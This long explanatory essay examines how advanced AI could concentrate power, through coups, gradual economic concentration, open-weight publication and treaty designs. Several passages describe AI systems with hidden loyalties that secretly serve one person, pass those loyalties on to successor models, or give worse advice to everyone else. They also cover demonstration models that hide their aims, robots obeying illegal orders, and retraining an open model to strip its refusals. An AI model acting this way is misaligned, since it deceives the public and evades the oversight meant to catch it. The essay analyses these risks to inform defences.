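Forethought's report is about AI that surpasses top human experts in fields like weapons development, political strategy and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. Forethought emphasizes that this is far beyond the AI of April 2025, and identifies three features of such AI that would make coups easier, even in established democracies.

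Leaders could make an AI workforce personally loyal to them. This could start without anyone plotting it. In one of the report's scenarios, a military under pressure from a foreign rival rushes to buy robot soldiers. The head of state is the commander-in-chief, so it seems natural for the robots to obey his orders. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but don't make clear which takes priority. When he later gives an illegal order, some of the robots carry it out.

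This danger exists even if the army is only partly automated. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out of the way. Davidson told Filan that a coup could succeed with only 10% of military AI systems loyal to the plotters if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. A rule requiring military AI to stand aside whenever the legal position is unclear might therefore help a coup succeed.

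AI could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve the public or the law while secretly serving one person. Researchers have already built demonstration models that hide their aims until they get a chance to act on them. Forethought worries most about the heads of AI companies, particularly once AI does most of the work of developing new AI. An executive could then have each generation of models pass a hidden loyalty on to the next, with no human employee involved. If the company were far ahead, there might be nobody outside it with the expertise to notice.

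Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to the most powerful AI. Rising development costs might leave fewer companies at the frontier, or a government might merge them into one project. Within a company, executives could restrict the best models to themselves for security or productivity reasons. When the report came out, companies had no duty to tell the public how capable their internal models were. Even without robot soldiers, someone with far better advice on strategy, law and persuasion than anyone else could use it to win elections and weaken courts.

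These dangers reinforce one another. An openly loyal AI workforce could build secretly loyal successors, and exclusive access to the best AI would make secret loyalties harder for outsiders to find. A secretly loyal system could also give its master full help while giving worse advice to everyone else.

### How large an AI workforce could be

Forethought estimates that by 2030 AI companies could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies of such a system. A copy can work all 8,760 hours in a year, while the average American worker puts in around 1,800, so each copy would work as many hours as almost five people. Forethought concludes that one project could control the equivalent of 5 million to 50 billion human workers.

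The range is very wide because nobody knows how much computation a human brain performs. It is based on the assumptions that AI will be as efficient as the brain and that the brain performs between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP per second. The paper's totals imply that a project would have about 10^23 FLOP per second available, roughly what 100 million H100 chips can do at full speed. Dividing that by the brain's figure gives the number of copies.

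| Assumed computation of a brain (FLOP per second) | Copies | Equivalent human workers |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10 billion | 50 billion |
| 10^15 | 100 million | 500 million |
| 10^17 | 1 million | 5 million |

For comparison, the report cites an estimate that research and development worldwide employs the equivalent of about 20 million full-time workers. The top row of the table is 2,500 times that number, and the bottom row is a quarter of it. Even five million tireless experts would be a huge staff for a single field such as weapons research. The report adds that greater skill could multiply the AI workers' productivity by ten or more.

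These figures measure how much thinking a project could pay for, not how much it could get done. Factories take time to build, experiments take time to run, and billions of copies might run out of useful things to think about. A company would also have to take chips away from paying customers, and those customers would probably notice. The argument about refusal doesn't depend on the top row, though. An army or a civil service has at most a few million people, so a workforce near the bottom of the range could replace one if the AI were good enough and had the robots it needed.

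### Concentration without a coup

In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Hadshar later described how power could become concentrated without anyone seizing it. She suggested thinking of AI systems as extra employees. In her scenario, a few companies and governments gain the equivalent of millions of efficient workers, while everyone else stays the same size. The large organizations make better decisions, negotiate better deals and influence public opinion more effectively. Over time, they come to decide which AI systems to build and who benefits from them.

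Ordinary people meanwhile lose their main source of leverage, their ability to work. An employer or a government can't take that ability from a worker and give it to someone else, even by locking the worker up. But it won't be worth much once AI can do everything of economic value. Today a billionaire who wants a bigger workforce has to find people who have the right skills and are willing to do the job, and very large organizations are hard to manage. With AI workers, the billionaire could buy more chips and run more copies. This would turn wealth into power faster, and the billionaire could then use that power to gain more wealth.

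Hadshar doesn't expect a country like the United States to abolish elections, but she describes how they could come to decide little even if every vote is counted. In her example, political parties help choose candidates with AI from big technology companies, and the AI is biased toward candidates the companies favor. Nobody has a job, so the candidates compete over who will give the public the most generous handouts. Voters are content because they are getting richer, while a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment and influences what people believe.

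Almost everyone would lose power in this scenario, including many people who are powerful now, so they would have reason to stop it. Hadshar considers this the strongest objection to her view. She replies that AI might change things faster than institutions can respond, and that wars or unemployment might take up everyone's attention. Rising returns on investments could also keep existing elites happy. And people might not notice in time, because ordinary corruption and a permanent shift of power can look alike at first.

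She also expects journalists, judges and the public to rely on AI to keep up with events, even if they don't fully trust it. A 2023 survey Carvalho cites gives some support to the worry that people won't notice. In it, 62% of respondents expected AI to have a major impact on the workforce within twenty years, but only 28% expected it to affect their own job.

Hadshar's account is harder to test than a forecast of a coup because there is no single event to look for. It also depends on AI replacing most or all human work. She said that if AI stopped improving at its current level, she wouldn't be very concerned about extreme concentration, only about the moderate kind that has happened before.

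If AI gets that far, competition between companies wouldn't be enough to prevent the problem. Carvalho notes that his prediction of a few dominant AI companies depends on how hard it is for competitors to catch up, but his prediction about democratic institutions does not. Workers whom AI can replace have little bargaining power however many AI companies there are.

### Could AI refuse illegal orders?

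Developers could train AI to obey the law rather than simply obey its owner. An army of such systems would be safer than a human army in one respect, because it wouldn't join a coup out of fear of ending up on the losing side. Developers already write rules for how their models should behave, but someone has to decide what those rules mean and check that the models follow them.

Forethought considers several ways for AI to handle cases where the rules are unclear, and finds problems with all of them. If AI follows the intentions of the people who wrote the rules, those people gain a great deal of power, especially if no other reader could have guessed their intentions. If AI defers to a court or a committee, its members could stage a coup themselves. Today a supreme court that claimed the powers of the president and the legislature would get little help from the army, but AI trained to defer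 to the court completely would obey. If AI interprets the text for itself, someone may find a loophole. Forethought's firmest recommendation is to test models on a vast number of unusual cases before anyone relies on them.

AI that followed every law might still help leaders at each step of dismantling their own democracies, because these leaders often fill the courts and legislature with loyalists and change the laws to give themselves more power. Davidson's main example of a democracy dismantled by its own leader is Venezuela, which went from a fairly healthy democracy in the mid-20th century to an authoritarian state by 2020. Davidson also thought that under current American law it might be completely legal to program military robots simply to follow the president's instructions.

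For these reasons, Forethought recommends not only that AI obey the law but also that no single person control enough military AI to stage a coup. Different officers could command separate groups of machines, or several officials could have to approve each major order, much as the crews who handle nuclear weapons work in pairs. More speculatively, Forethought suggests forbidding autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens. Training AI to obey the law seems well worth doing, but it protects people only as long as nobody can quietly change the law or the training.

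### Would rivals keep each other in check?

Competition for staff and customers keeps some check on the leading companies, as Leicht argued. Forethought agrees that this helps, but considers the risk of a coup serious even with several frontier projects, and significantly higher with only one.

The main worry is that a small lead could quickly become a large one once AI can do AI research. Suppose two companies are six months apart, and the leader reaches the point where AI makes its research ten times faster. By the time the follower reaches that point, the leader has made five years' worth of progress at the old pace. This simplest version of the argument leaves out a lot. Research might slow down for lack of compute, and the follower could copy published ideas, steal secrets or recruit the leader's staff. But a government that relies on rivalry between companies to protect it should want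 to know early if the gap is growing, and companies have an incentive to hide that.

Rivalry between companies also does nothing to stop a head of state who buys from all of them. Competition between rulers could make them treat people worse. The blogger cousin_it, who opposes restricting powerful AI to a few people, argues that spending resources on ordinary people would be a handicap for AI-assisted rulers competing with each other, so the likely winners would be the rulers who cared least about those people.

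### Would a secure ruler govern well?

Cousin_it made that argument in a debate with Seth Herd, a writer on AI alignment who believes that one person commanding superintelligence might govern well. *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?* (Herd and cousin_it, 2026) contains their final statements, written after about ten rounds of exchanging private drafts. Both would prefer that nobody built such AI, or that it followed good values instead of one person's orders. They disagree about how bad a single ruler would be if neither happened.

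Herd's full argument, in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026), starts from the claim that most people, including most powerful people, wish others more good than harm. He thinks past rulers behaved badly largely because they were in danger. They had rivals who might kill them, they needed their subjects' labor or land, and their advisers told them what they wanted to hear. A ruler with an obedient superintelligence and no rivals would be perfectly safe. Such a ruler could make everyone rich at almost no cost and get honest advice from the AI. Herd therefore thinks secure power would tend to make people better over decades or centuries. He puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90% to 99%, and of a very bad one at 1% to 10%.

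Herd cites a Soviet regional party chief who promised Khrushchev that he would triple meat production, then had so many animals slaughtered that he crippled production in the following years. Herd attributes many of the deaths under dictatorships to this kind of ignorance and mismanagement, which good advice could prevent. He also argues that Russian nobles mistreated their serfs mostly out of greed and only rarely out of cruelty, though he admits that everything he knows about the period came from asking AI models.

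Cousin_it draws the opposite lesson from history. King Leopold II ruled the Belgians well and the Congolese horribly at the same time, so his character can't explain the difference. The Congolese had much less power to resist him. Herd replies that Leopold wanted rubber, and that a ruler with superintelligence wouldn't need to exploit anyone. Cousin_it points out that the early United States didn't need Native Americans' labor, and that didn't protect them. Herd answers that settlers wanted Native Americans' land, which would also matter less to someone who could have whole galaxies.

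Even a well-meaning ruler could impose a religion or an ideology on everyone. Cousin_it doubts that honest advice would prevent this, because rulers like agreement and would choose an AI that agreed with them. Herd thinks most rulers wouldn't deliberately ask an AI to flatter them, but concedes in a footnote that people avoid those who raise painful questions, and that this would lead rulers to tell their AI to be sycophantic.

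One reader of the debate also pointed out that people often improve because life forces them to, and compared the ruler to a three-year-old who gets everything he asks for and never has to grow up. The ruler might also ask for a strange change to his own mind early on and then never want to become wiser. Another reader thought Herd was excusing people who hurt others for profit, when a willingness to do that is much of what makes someone bad. Herd replied that profit would no longer be a motive.

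Herd is right that nobody has ever held power like this, so the history of kings and dictators is weak evidence. But that history is then also poor support for his own optimism, and he says the psychological evidence is indirect. His numbers aren't very comforting either, because even his lowest estimate of the risk of a horrible outcome is as large as the 1% extinction risk that Pope and Belrose thought too small to justify a pause.

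Rule by a good person would also be lock-in. Herd's own list of dangers includes a basically decent person who makes a huge moral mistake, such as failing to recognize that some AI systems can suffer, and never corrects it. People who notice such a mistake in a democracy can campaign and vote to correct it, but under Herd's ruler they could only hope to persuade him.

Herd accepts concentrated power mainly because he thinks giving powerful AI to everyone would be worse, since more people could build terrible weapons or lose control of their AI. He says he would be undecided between concentrating AI and distributing it if misaligned AI weren't a serious concern. He would prefer a slowdown or a pause to either, if governments could achieve it. His argument therefore gives little support to someone who opposes pauses because they believe AI is easy to control.

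### What Forethought would do about it

Forethought's remedies are mostly meant to ensure that no one person can misuse powerful AI without others finding out and being able to stop it. Forethought recommends that armed forces buy their AI from several independent suppliers. It also recommends that these suppliers use AI from different developers to design their products, because one compromised model could otherwise affect every weapon in the army.

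Independent auditors should check models for hidden loyalties, with access to the training data, the code and the models' internal workings. A company's security should protect its models from its own senior executives as well as from foreign spies. Whistleblowers should have legal protection and a safe way to report what they know.

The paper also proposes that companies share access to their best AI, more or less widely depending on what it can do. The public would get most tools for strategy and general office work. People who protect critical computer systems would get AI with strong hacking abilities before anyone else, so they could fix weaknesses. AI that can design weapons would not be available to the public, but several branches of government would oversee it. Legislators from all the main parties, and not only the president's staff, would know what the most advanced systems could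 do.

For the same reasons, the report advises against merging frontier development into a single national project unless this is necessary to reduce other dangers. A lone project would have no competitor able to check its work, less reason to share its best models, and no backup supplier if something went wrong. But it could also end the race between companies, spend more on safety and guard its models better against theft. If a government went ahead anyway, the report recommends that legislators, courts and ideally allied countries oversee the project, and that several companies sell access to its models.

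A leader determined to seize power could try to remove all of these protections. Forethought replies that a government can't change a supplier's contract terms by itself, and that other powerful people would resist losing their access and influence. It also thinks that many would-be dictators are opportunists who would never try without an easy opportunity. This is plausible while several groups have comparable power, but much less so once one group is far more powerful than the rest. Forethought therefore wants the protections in place before AI becomes capable enough to help with a coup.

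Several of the remedies would give governments more authority over AI companies. The report supports closer oversight and suggests that regulators might have to approve some dangerous projects in advance. This requirement would resemble the approval panel that worried Pope, although Forethought would divide the authority among more people and let rival parties watch one another.

The remedies also take time to build, and methods for detecting hidden loyalties are still at an early stage. Someone who fears coups more than misaligned AI could therefore want development to slow down until auditors and legislators are ready. That slowdown would have to cover the security services too, for the reasons Bostrom gave.

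## Open and decentralized development as the safeguard

A slowdown that binds armies and spy agencies as well as companies would be very hard to negotiate. Many people who expect AI to be controllable would rather let development continue and try to make sure that nobody's AI is much better than everybody else's. If newspapers, opposition parties, small companies and small countries all have AI about as good as the president's or the richest company's, they can check official claims, fix holes in their own software and compete for the same customers. This approach doesn't require anyone to trust a treaty inspector or a chief executive. The main way to spread AI this widely is to publish the weights of good models.

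The plan depends on AI being controllable, since publishing a misaligned model would put copies of it beyond anyone's reach.

### Howard's case against licensing

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, argued for openness in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a reply to the white paper *Frontier AI Regulation*. *Frontier AI Regulation* called for safety standards for building frontier models and suggested that developers might need a license. Many of the people who wrote it had links to OpenAI or Google. Howard thought these rules could create an imbalance of power severe enough to destroy society.

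Howard compared general-purpose models to computers and pens, because their makers cannot guarantee that nobody will use them to do harm. A regulator who insists on a guarantee will therefore keep the model itself from the public and allow only a restricted service, such as ChatGPT. The company's staff still have the whole model and can retrain it for new purposes, study its internal workings and use it to build the next one, so their advantage grows. A licensing board would decide who could join them, and Howard thought this board might become the most powerful group in the world.

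He expected everyone who wanted power or money to seek unrestricted access to the leading models. Large companies and governments could spend the $100 million or so that such a model cost in 2023. Others could steal the weights, which are easy to copy, or bribe somebody who had them. Ambitious people would seek jobs at the companies with big models or in the departments that regulated them. Law-abiding people without $100 million would have only the restricted service.

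Howard also wrote that governments can't stop weights from spreading or enforce limits on training. If that were entirely true, licensing would concentrate little power, because everyone would soon have the models. His argument is strongest if the controls keep the models from ordinary users but not from rich organizations and thieves.

Howard wanted governments to regulate how people use AI and leave its development alone. People who harm others with AI would be liable. Anyone connecting AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it, and some connections would need safety checks first. He thought that developing a model can't hurt anyone, because a model only calculates until somebody puts it to use. That has become harder to believe since OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face during testing. Howard also thought there was plenty of time, citing a forecast that put the chance of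 transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 below 1%, but progress since 2023 has made that a poor reason to wait.

His worry about restricted services has held up better. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026) describes an Anthropic policy that let its AI silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing systems. The company dropped the policy after researchers objected. Nobody could have silently worsened the answers for people running a published model on their own machines.

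### Defending people without a central authority

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, worries more about AI than Howard does but is equally suspicious of central control. Unchained quotes him complaining that both AI enthusiasts and their opponents too often plan to give a small group "extreme and opaque power" and hope for the best.

In his November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, Buterin proposed d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized or differential and "acc" for acceleration. He wants people to speed up inventions that make attacks harder rather than easier, and he especially favors defenses that work without a central authority deciding who deserves protection. For example, clean indoor air slows an epidemic whoever started it, and secure software resists both criminals and secret police. Buterin has compared this protection to geography,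 arguing that people on an island that enemies can hardly reach can be open and democratic, while people on an open steppe have to conquer or be conquered.

Buterin doesn't oppose every delay. For the same essay, he ran nine Twitter polls asking people to choose between delaying highly advanced AI by ten years and letting one group monopolize it. The delay won every time, whether the monopolist was a company, a government or an international body. Followers of a cryptocurrency founder aren't a representative sample, but one might have expected them to oppose restrictions more than most people do.

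In *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence*, Buterin (2025) preferred to start with liability rules. If these turned out to be too weak, he suggested that governments should be able to cut the world's available compute by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Industrial-scale AI chips would stop working unless they received new signatures every week from several international bodies. The signers would still have a great deal of power, but the same signatures would unlock every chip, so they couldn't switch off an enemy's data center and leave a friend's running.

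Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue for more ordinary defenses. *AI as Normal Technology*, their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, contrasts nonproliferation (keeping powerful AI in few hands) with resilience (preparing society to withstand misuse). Their example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into revealing a password. An AI system asked to write a persuasive email often can't tell whether the request comes from a criminal or a marketing department. Email filters and web browsers have more information, so they are better places to stop the fraud.

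Narayanan and Kapoor also think nonproliferation makes society brittle. If everyone relies on a few companies to keep dangerous AI contained, one theft or failed safeguard can leave people with no other defense. Resilience means spreading the work of defense among many institutions, including software companies, hospitals, newspapers and courts.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the case in November in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call resilience the most neglected part of society's defenses, and they expect highly capable models to remain widely available and capabilities to keep improving quickly. They also accept that slowing the pace of change can gain valuable time. Like Buterin, they leave room for some delay, so their position fits poorly with the view that any pause leads to tyranny.

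The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to make society more resilient to the effects of AI, according to *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026). But the foundation is tied to OpenAI, one of the companies whose power is in question, so it is an unlikely source of independence from them.

These defenses seem to work better against many weak attackers than against one strong ruler. Vaccines and secure software would do little against a head of state with a loyal robot army. A free press and protected whistleblowers might help if they acted early enough, but they would also need AI good enough to help them understand what the government's AI was doing.

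In his 2023 essay, Pope called for regulation to prevent long-lasting, extreme differences between the AI available to the public and the AI available to the rich, politicians and security services. He also wanted governments to forbid the use of AI for mass censorship or control of their own people, and to oppose such uses abroad.

Pope also proposed a "right to refuse simulation". He imagined an attacker who trains a model to imitate how a particular person learns and changes their mind. The attacker tries millions of messages on the model until some sequence produces the desired belief, then arranges for the real person to see the same sequence. He thought this would be feasible without AI more capable than GPT-4, though no existing model was suitable. A legal right could stop companies from doing this openly. His other proposals included an appeals process against politically motivated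 AI rules and an office to advise on how policies affect personal autonomy.

Some of this would also need a powerful enforcer. Someone would have to be allowed to check whether a security service has much better AI than the public, and someone would have to be able to order the service to share it or stop using it. A ban on AI censorship is simpler, but the government would have to enforce it against itself. Independent courts could help with that in a democracy, but a dictatorship would probably never pass the ban.

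### What people get when a company publishes its weights

People who download a model's weights can run and modify it, but they can't reproduce its training. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) reserves the term "open source" for models whose developers also release the training data and code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases included the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

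Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released this autumn, shows what a downloadable model can leave out. According to Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company gave its earlier model, K3, much more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) across hundreds of areas of work. Someone who downloads K3.1 Pro gets the skills it learned, but not the practice tasks, the system that ran them, or the engineers who know what went wrong during training. They can therefore adapt the model much more easily than they can build its successor.

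They also need hardware. K3 has nearly 3 trillion weights, which take up about 1.5 terabytes even when each is compressed to half a byte. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it takes 19 of them just to hold the model. A university or a medium-sized company can afford that, but households can run only much smaller models.

Many users of large open models rent them from a hosting company. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such company, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day, about twice what OpenAI's service for developers handled at the end of March. Renting still spreads power to some extent, because several hosts can offer the same model and a customer cut off by one can go to another.

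David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker are more skeptical. In *Open (For Business)* (2023) they accept that openness lets people examine, reuse and build on AI, but argue that openness alone doesn't weaken large companies' control of the industry. Anyone building on an open model still needs chips, data and people to prepare the data, and the largest companies have the most of all three. Openness can even help those companies. Meta and Google gave away PyTorch and TensorFlow, the main software tools for building AI. Outside developers improved the tools for free, and what they built fitted easily into the companies' own systems.

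Publication is still useful despite this criticism. A newspaper with a good open model is better off than one without, even if Meta benefits too. But the criticism means that people with equally good AI can have very unequal power, like the citizen and the ministry in Pope's argument, so ownership of compute matters as much as access to the weights.

The need for compute also makes it hard for the public to train its own new models. *All Watched Over* (2026) points out that computers became smaller and more widely distributed in the 1970s, while AI is moving into ever larger data centers that few organizations can afford. Howard hoped people would get around this by connecting their machines over the internet. In 2023 the world used more computing capacity for games than for AI, and he suggested gamers could install a program to help train an open model.

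Chips training a model together have to exchange enormous amounts of data, which is hard over home internet connections because they are far slower than the cables inside a data center. Engineers have partly solved this by letting each site train alone for a while, then share a compressed summary of its changes to the model. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes the largest run of this kind up to March 2026. Volunteers, who could join or leave freely, trained a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens.

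Training usually takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the volunteers performed about 5 × 10^23 FLOP. Meta used about 80 times as much, nearly 4 × 10^25 FLOP, to train Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model released in July 2024. The volunteers also contributed servers full of data-center chips, and gaming computers would have been much less useful. Howard was right that people can train serious models this way, but they are nowhere near the frontier. If they ever get close, decentralized development will depend much less on large companies, and a treaty that relies on monitoring data centers will be much harder to enforce.

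Public funding could also pay for open models. Mozilla describes a Swiss consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. The release includes everything that commercial releases leave out, but no public project has yet produced a model as capable as the companies' best.

### How far behind the public is

As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each major open model's lag from the date a publicly available closed model first scored as high on a common index. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when Meta published it, and DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that drew wide attention in January 2025, was 130.

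Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. The leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Anyone relying on open models to limit the power of American companies is therefore relying mostly on Chinese companies.

Other measurements give somewhat different lags. Mozilla cites Epoch AI's average of about four months. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October, before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights, but caution that some of the scores come from only a few tests. They also report that Epoch AI gave six models eleven tasks from its own work. The open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, which the best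 closed models did fairly well. Benchmark scores may therefore make open models look closer to the frontier than they are in practice.

All these figures compare publicly available models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Their staff could therefore be several more months ahead, which would be hard for anyone outside to check.

As with rival companies, a lead of a few months would matter much more if AI research sped up. Suppose insiders stay six months ahead of everyone else while progress becomes five times as fast. Three months after the speed-up began, their lead would equal 18 months of progress at the present rate, with 3 from before the speed-up and 15 from after it. After six months, it would equal 6 × 5 = 30 months. The public's best AI would then be about as far behind the insiders' as the models of June 2024, just before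 Meta released Llama 3.1, are behind today's (December 2026).

Mozilla's report provides a way to express this in terms of what the AI can do. It uses data from METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of the tasks, in human working time, that a model completes about half the time. For closed models, this length has been doubling every 5.5 months. If it keeps doubling with each 5.5 months' worth of progress, the insiders' advantage grows as follows.

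| Insiders' lead | Task length compared with the public's AI, present pace | Progress in the lead at five times the pace | Task length compared with the public's AI, five times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 months | 1.2 times as long | 6 months | 2.1 times as long |
| 3 months | 1.5 times as long | 15 months | 6.6 times as long |
| 6 months | 2.1 times as long | 30 months | 44 times as long |

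At today's pace of AI progress, a six-month lead gives insiders AI that can manage two days' work when the public's can manage one. If progress were five times faster, the same lead could give them AI that manages about two months of working days. To keep the gap from growing, open developers would have to cut their lag from six months to about five weeks.

The fivefold speed-up is an assumption. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that AI can yet do open-ended research, and report that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote in their tests. Open developers could also use published AI to speed up their own work, though with less compute. And the ability to do longer tasks doesn't automatically give someone power over others. Still, the example shows why a lag that looks harmless today isn't necessarily a permanent safeguard.

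### A few companies decide what to publish

Companies can choose whether to publish their models. A company that is behind has a good commercial reason to publish its model weights, because free weights attract users who would otherwise pay the leader. Once it catches up, it can charge for access instead. Cloutier and colleagues note that good, cheap open models could be disastrous for the leading companies' profit margins, so those companies have little reason to release their own best work.

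Alibaba may be an example of a company changing its mind as it catches up. It has published many of its Qwen models, but it did not release the weights of Qwen4-Max when it launched the model in mid-November, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). Alibaba claims the model rivals those of Anthropic and OpenAI. Other companies have moved the opposite way. Amazon, for example, published Ergo two weeks later. For now, enough companies publish their models that one can stop without much effect on the public, but if the two or three best all stopped, the lag would start growing immediately.

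Governments can influence the decision too. According to Mozilla's report, Washington debated a ban on open weights this summer and decided against it. In October, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers and simplify licensing for open-source exports, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). These terms are fairly friendly to open source, but if a company needs a license to publish a new model abroad, officials can refuse it, however simple the form. Much of the world's access to good open models could then depend on an authoritarian government's permission.

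People would keep the models they had already downloaded and could go on improving them. That is an advantage over a paid service, which a company can shut off overnight. But an old model is a poor check on a government with a new one, and it falls behind faster if AI progress speeds up.

A government could make publication more reliable by paying for public models or by requiring companies to release their weights after a fixed delay. Citizens would then depend on the government to keep its promise. People who do not trust governments to run a pause may not find this very reassuring, although a legislature that failed to fund a public model would do less harm than an inspection agency that abused its powers.

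### Attackers can download the weights too

The strongest reason to restrict the publication of models is that nobody can undo it. If a company discovers that its paid service helps criminals, it can cut them off or change the model, but it can't recall a published model that thousands of people have copied. Anyone with a copy can also retrain it to ignore its maker's rules.

Some of the attackers will be governments. A dictator can use an open model to read citizens' messages, and no foreign company can prevent this by refusing to supply the model. Openness weakens companies' power over everyone else but may strengthen a government's power over its own people. Citizens can use the same model to write secure software or organize in secret, but they have fewer computers to run it on than the police do.

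*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot tried to make K3.1 Pro less useful to hackers by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data before publishing it. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with the material solved 90.5% of the tasks, the published version solved 81%, and the earlier K3 solved 33.3%. Removing the material therefore cancelled about a sixth of the improvement over K3, and the rest is available to hackers.

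Another open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7% on the same test. One publisher's caution doesn't achieve much when attackers can choose a competitor's model. Moonshot's precaution also created a small capability gap between the company and the public, because it trained a version that is better at hacking than the one it released.

Removing dangerous material from training data may work better where the knowledge is more specialized. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed text relevant to biological weapons from the training data for models with about 7 billion parameters. Even 10,000 steps of further training on such text did not give the models the missing knowledge. But they could still use the information if someone supplied it in a prompt, for example through a search tool. The models were also small, and a much larger one might infer more of the missing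 information.

The usual reply is that defenders get the same tools. Howard asked readers how much safer they would feel if the world's best experts on computer security and biological weapons could all study powerful AI and share their results, compared with a few employees of one company. This argument is persuasive for software, because a programmer who uses an open model to find a flaw can fix it and protect everyone who installs the update from that attack. Many people don't update, and attackers need to find only one flaw that the defenders missed, but defenders can at least work as fast as attackers.

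Defenders do better if they get the AI first. If a closed model can find dangerous flaws three months before any open model can, the people who maintain important software have three months to use it. The same lag gives insiders power over the public, so cutting it to five weeks, as in the example above, would reduce that danger but leave defenders less time to prepare. Forethought's proposal to give powerful hacking tools to defenders first is a reasonable compromise, but someone has to decide who counts as a defender.

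Biological threats are harder to defend against because immune systems can't be updated remotely like software. Developing, testing and distributing a vaccine takes months at best, and a contagious disease can spread around the world in weeks. In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* (2023), Gopal and colleagues asked people to pose as attackers seeking the 1918 influenza virus. The ordinary version of Meta's Llama 2 usually refused to help, but a version retrained to remove its restrictions gave some participants nearly all the key information.

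The experiment showed how easily someone can remove a published model's restrictions. It didn't show how much the model helped, because it had no comparison group using only a search engine. Knowing how to obtain a virus is also different from having the laboratory skills to make one. Much stronger open models now exist and may provide more of the missing help, so the lack of a good comparison is less reassuring than it was in 2023.

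Howard's answer was to protect the places where people can use information to make a weapon. If a benchtop DNA printer could produce a dangerous pathogen, governments could secure all such printers, which he thought would be a big job but much smaller than restricting the world's computers. Buterin would add cleaner air and other protections that work against any pathogen. Both ideas seem good regardless of one's view of open models. Securing the printers would still require an authority that can inspect laboratories and their suppliers, but it would know much less about ordinary people than one that monitored their computers.

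The weak point is timing, because companies can publish a new model in an afternoon, but replacing the ventilation in schools and offices takes years. People who think the biological danger will arrive before such defenses want to restrict publication itself, as *AI 2040: Plan A* would do by banning advanced open weights. The ban would give defenders more time, but the public would lose its best way of keeping up with insiders, so the treaty would need another way to stop insiders from using their lead.

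## Treaties designed to spread power

Some treaty designers try to write in protections against insiders who have better AI. They accept that enforcing a limit gives somebody power, so they specify who gets that power and who can watch those who hold it. This aim is fairly new, and some earlier proposals would have deliberately put all frontier AI in one place.

### One organization with the sole right to build

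In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would ban everyone else from developing it and share the benefits among themselves. Companies could still build narrow AI for specific tasks.

A monopoly like this would end the race between companies and give inspectors only one place to watch. But if its AI were controllable, whoever ran the consortium would have, on a global scale, the unchecked power that Forethought fears a single national project could create.

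Forethought's Hadshar and Davidson examined the national version in 2024, when some Americans wanted an AI project modeled on the Manhattan Project. They asked whether the West should have one project to build advanced AI or several. They found it unclear whether merging projects would calm the race with China or better protect the models from theft, but tentatively concluded that it would be a mistake because it would concentrate so much power.

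A consortium of many governments would have one advantage over a national project, because no single president could give it orders. But this only helps if the member governments keep distrusting each other and can all see how the consortium trains its AI.

People who plan for centralized projects know that insiders could try to seize power. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends a geopolitics division that would prepare for emergencies, including internal power grabs, stolen weights and threats of military action. But if the project's own leaders attempted the power grab, the division might well report to them.

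### A halt governed by two countries

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's November 2025 draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban everyone from building superintelligence until the danger had passed. The United States and China would lead a coalition to enforce the ban and would try to bring in every other country.

The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require monitoring and the coalition's approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. Meta used about forty times the upper limit to train Llama 3.1 405B. The volunteers who trained Covenant-72B used about half the upper limit, so they would have needed the coalition's approval.

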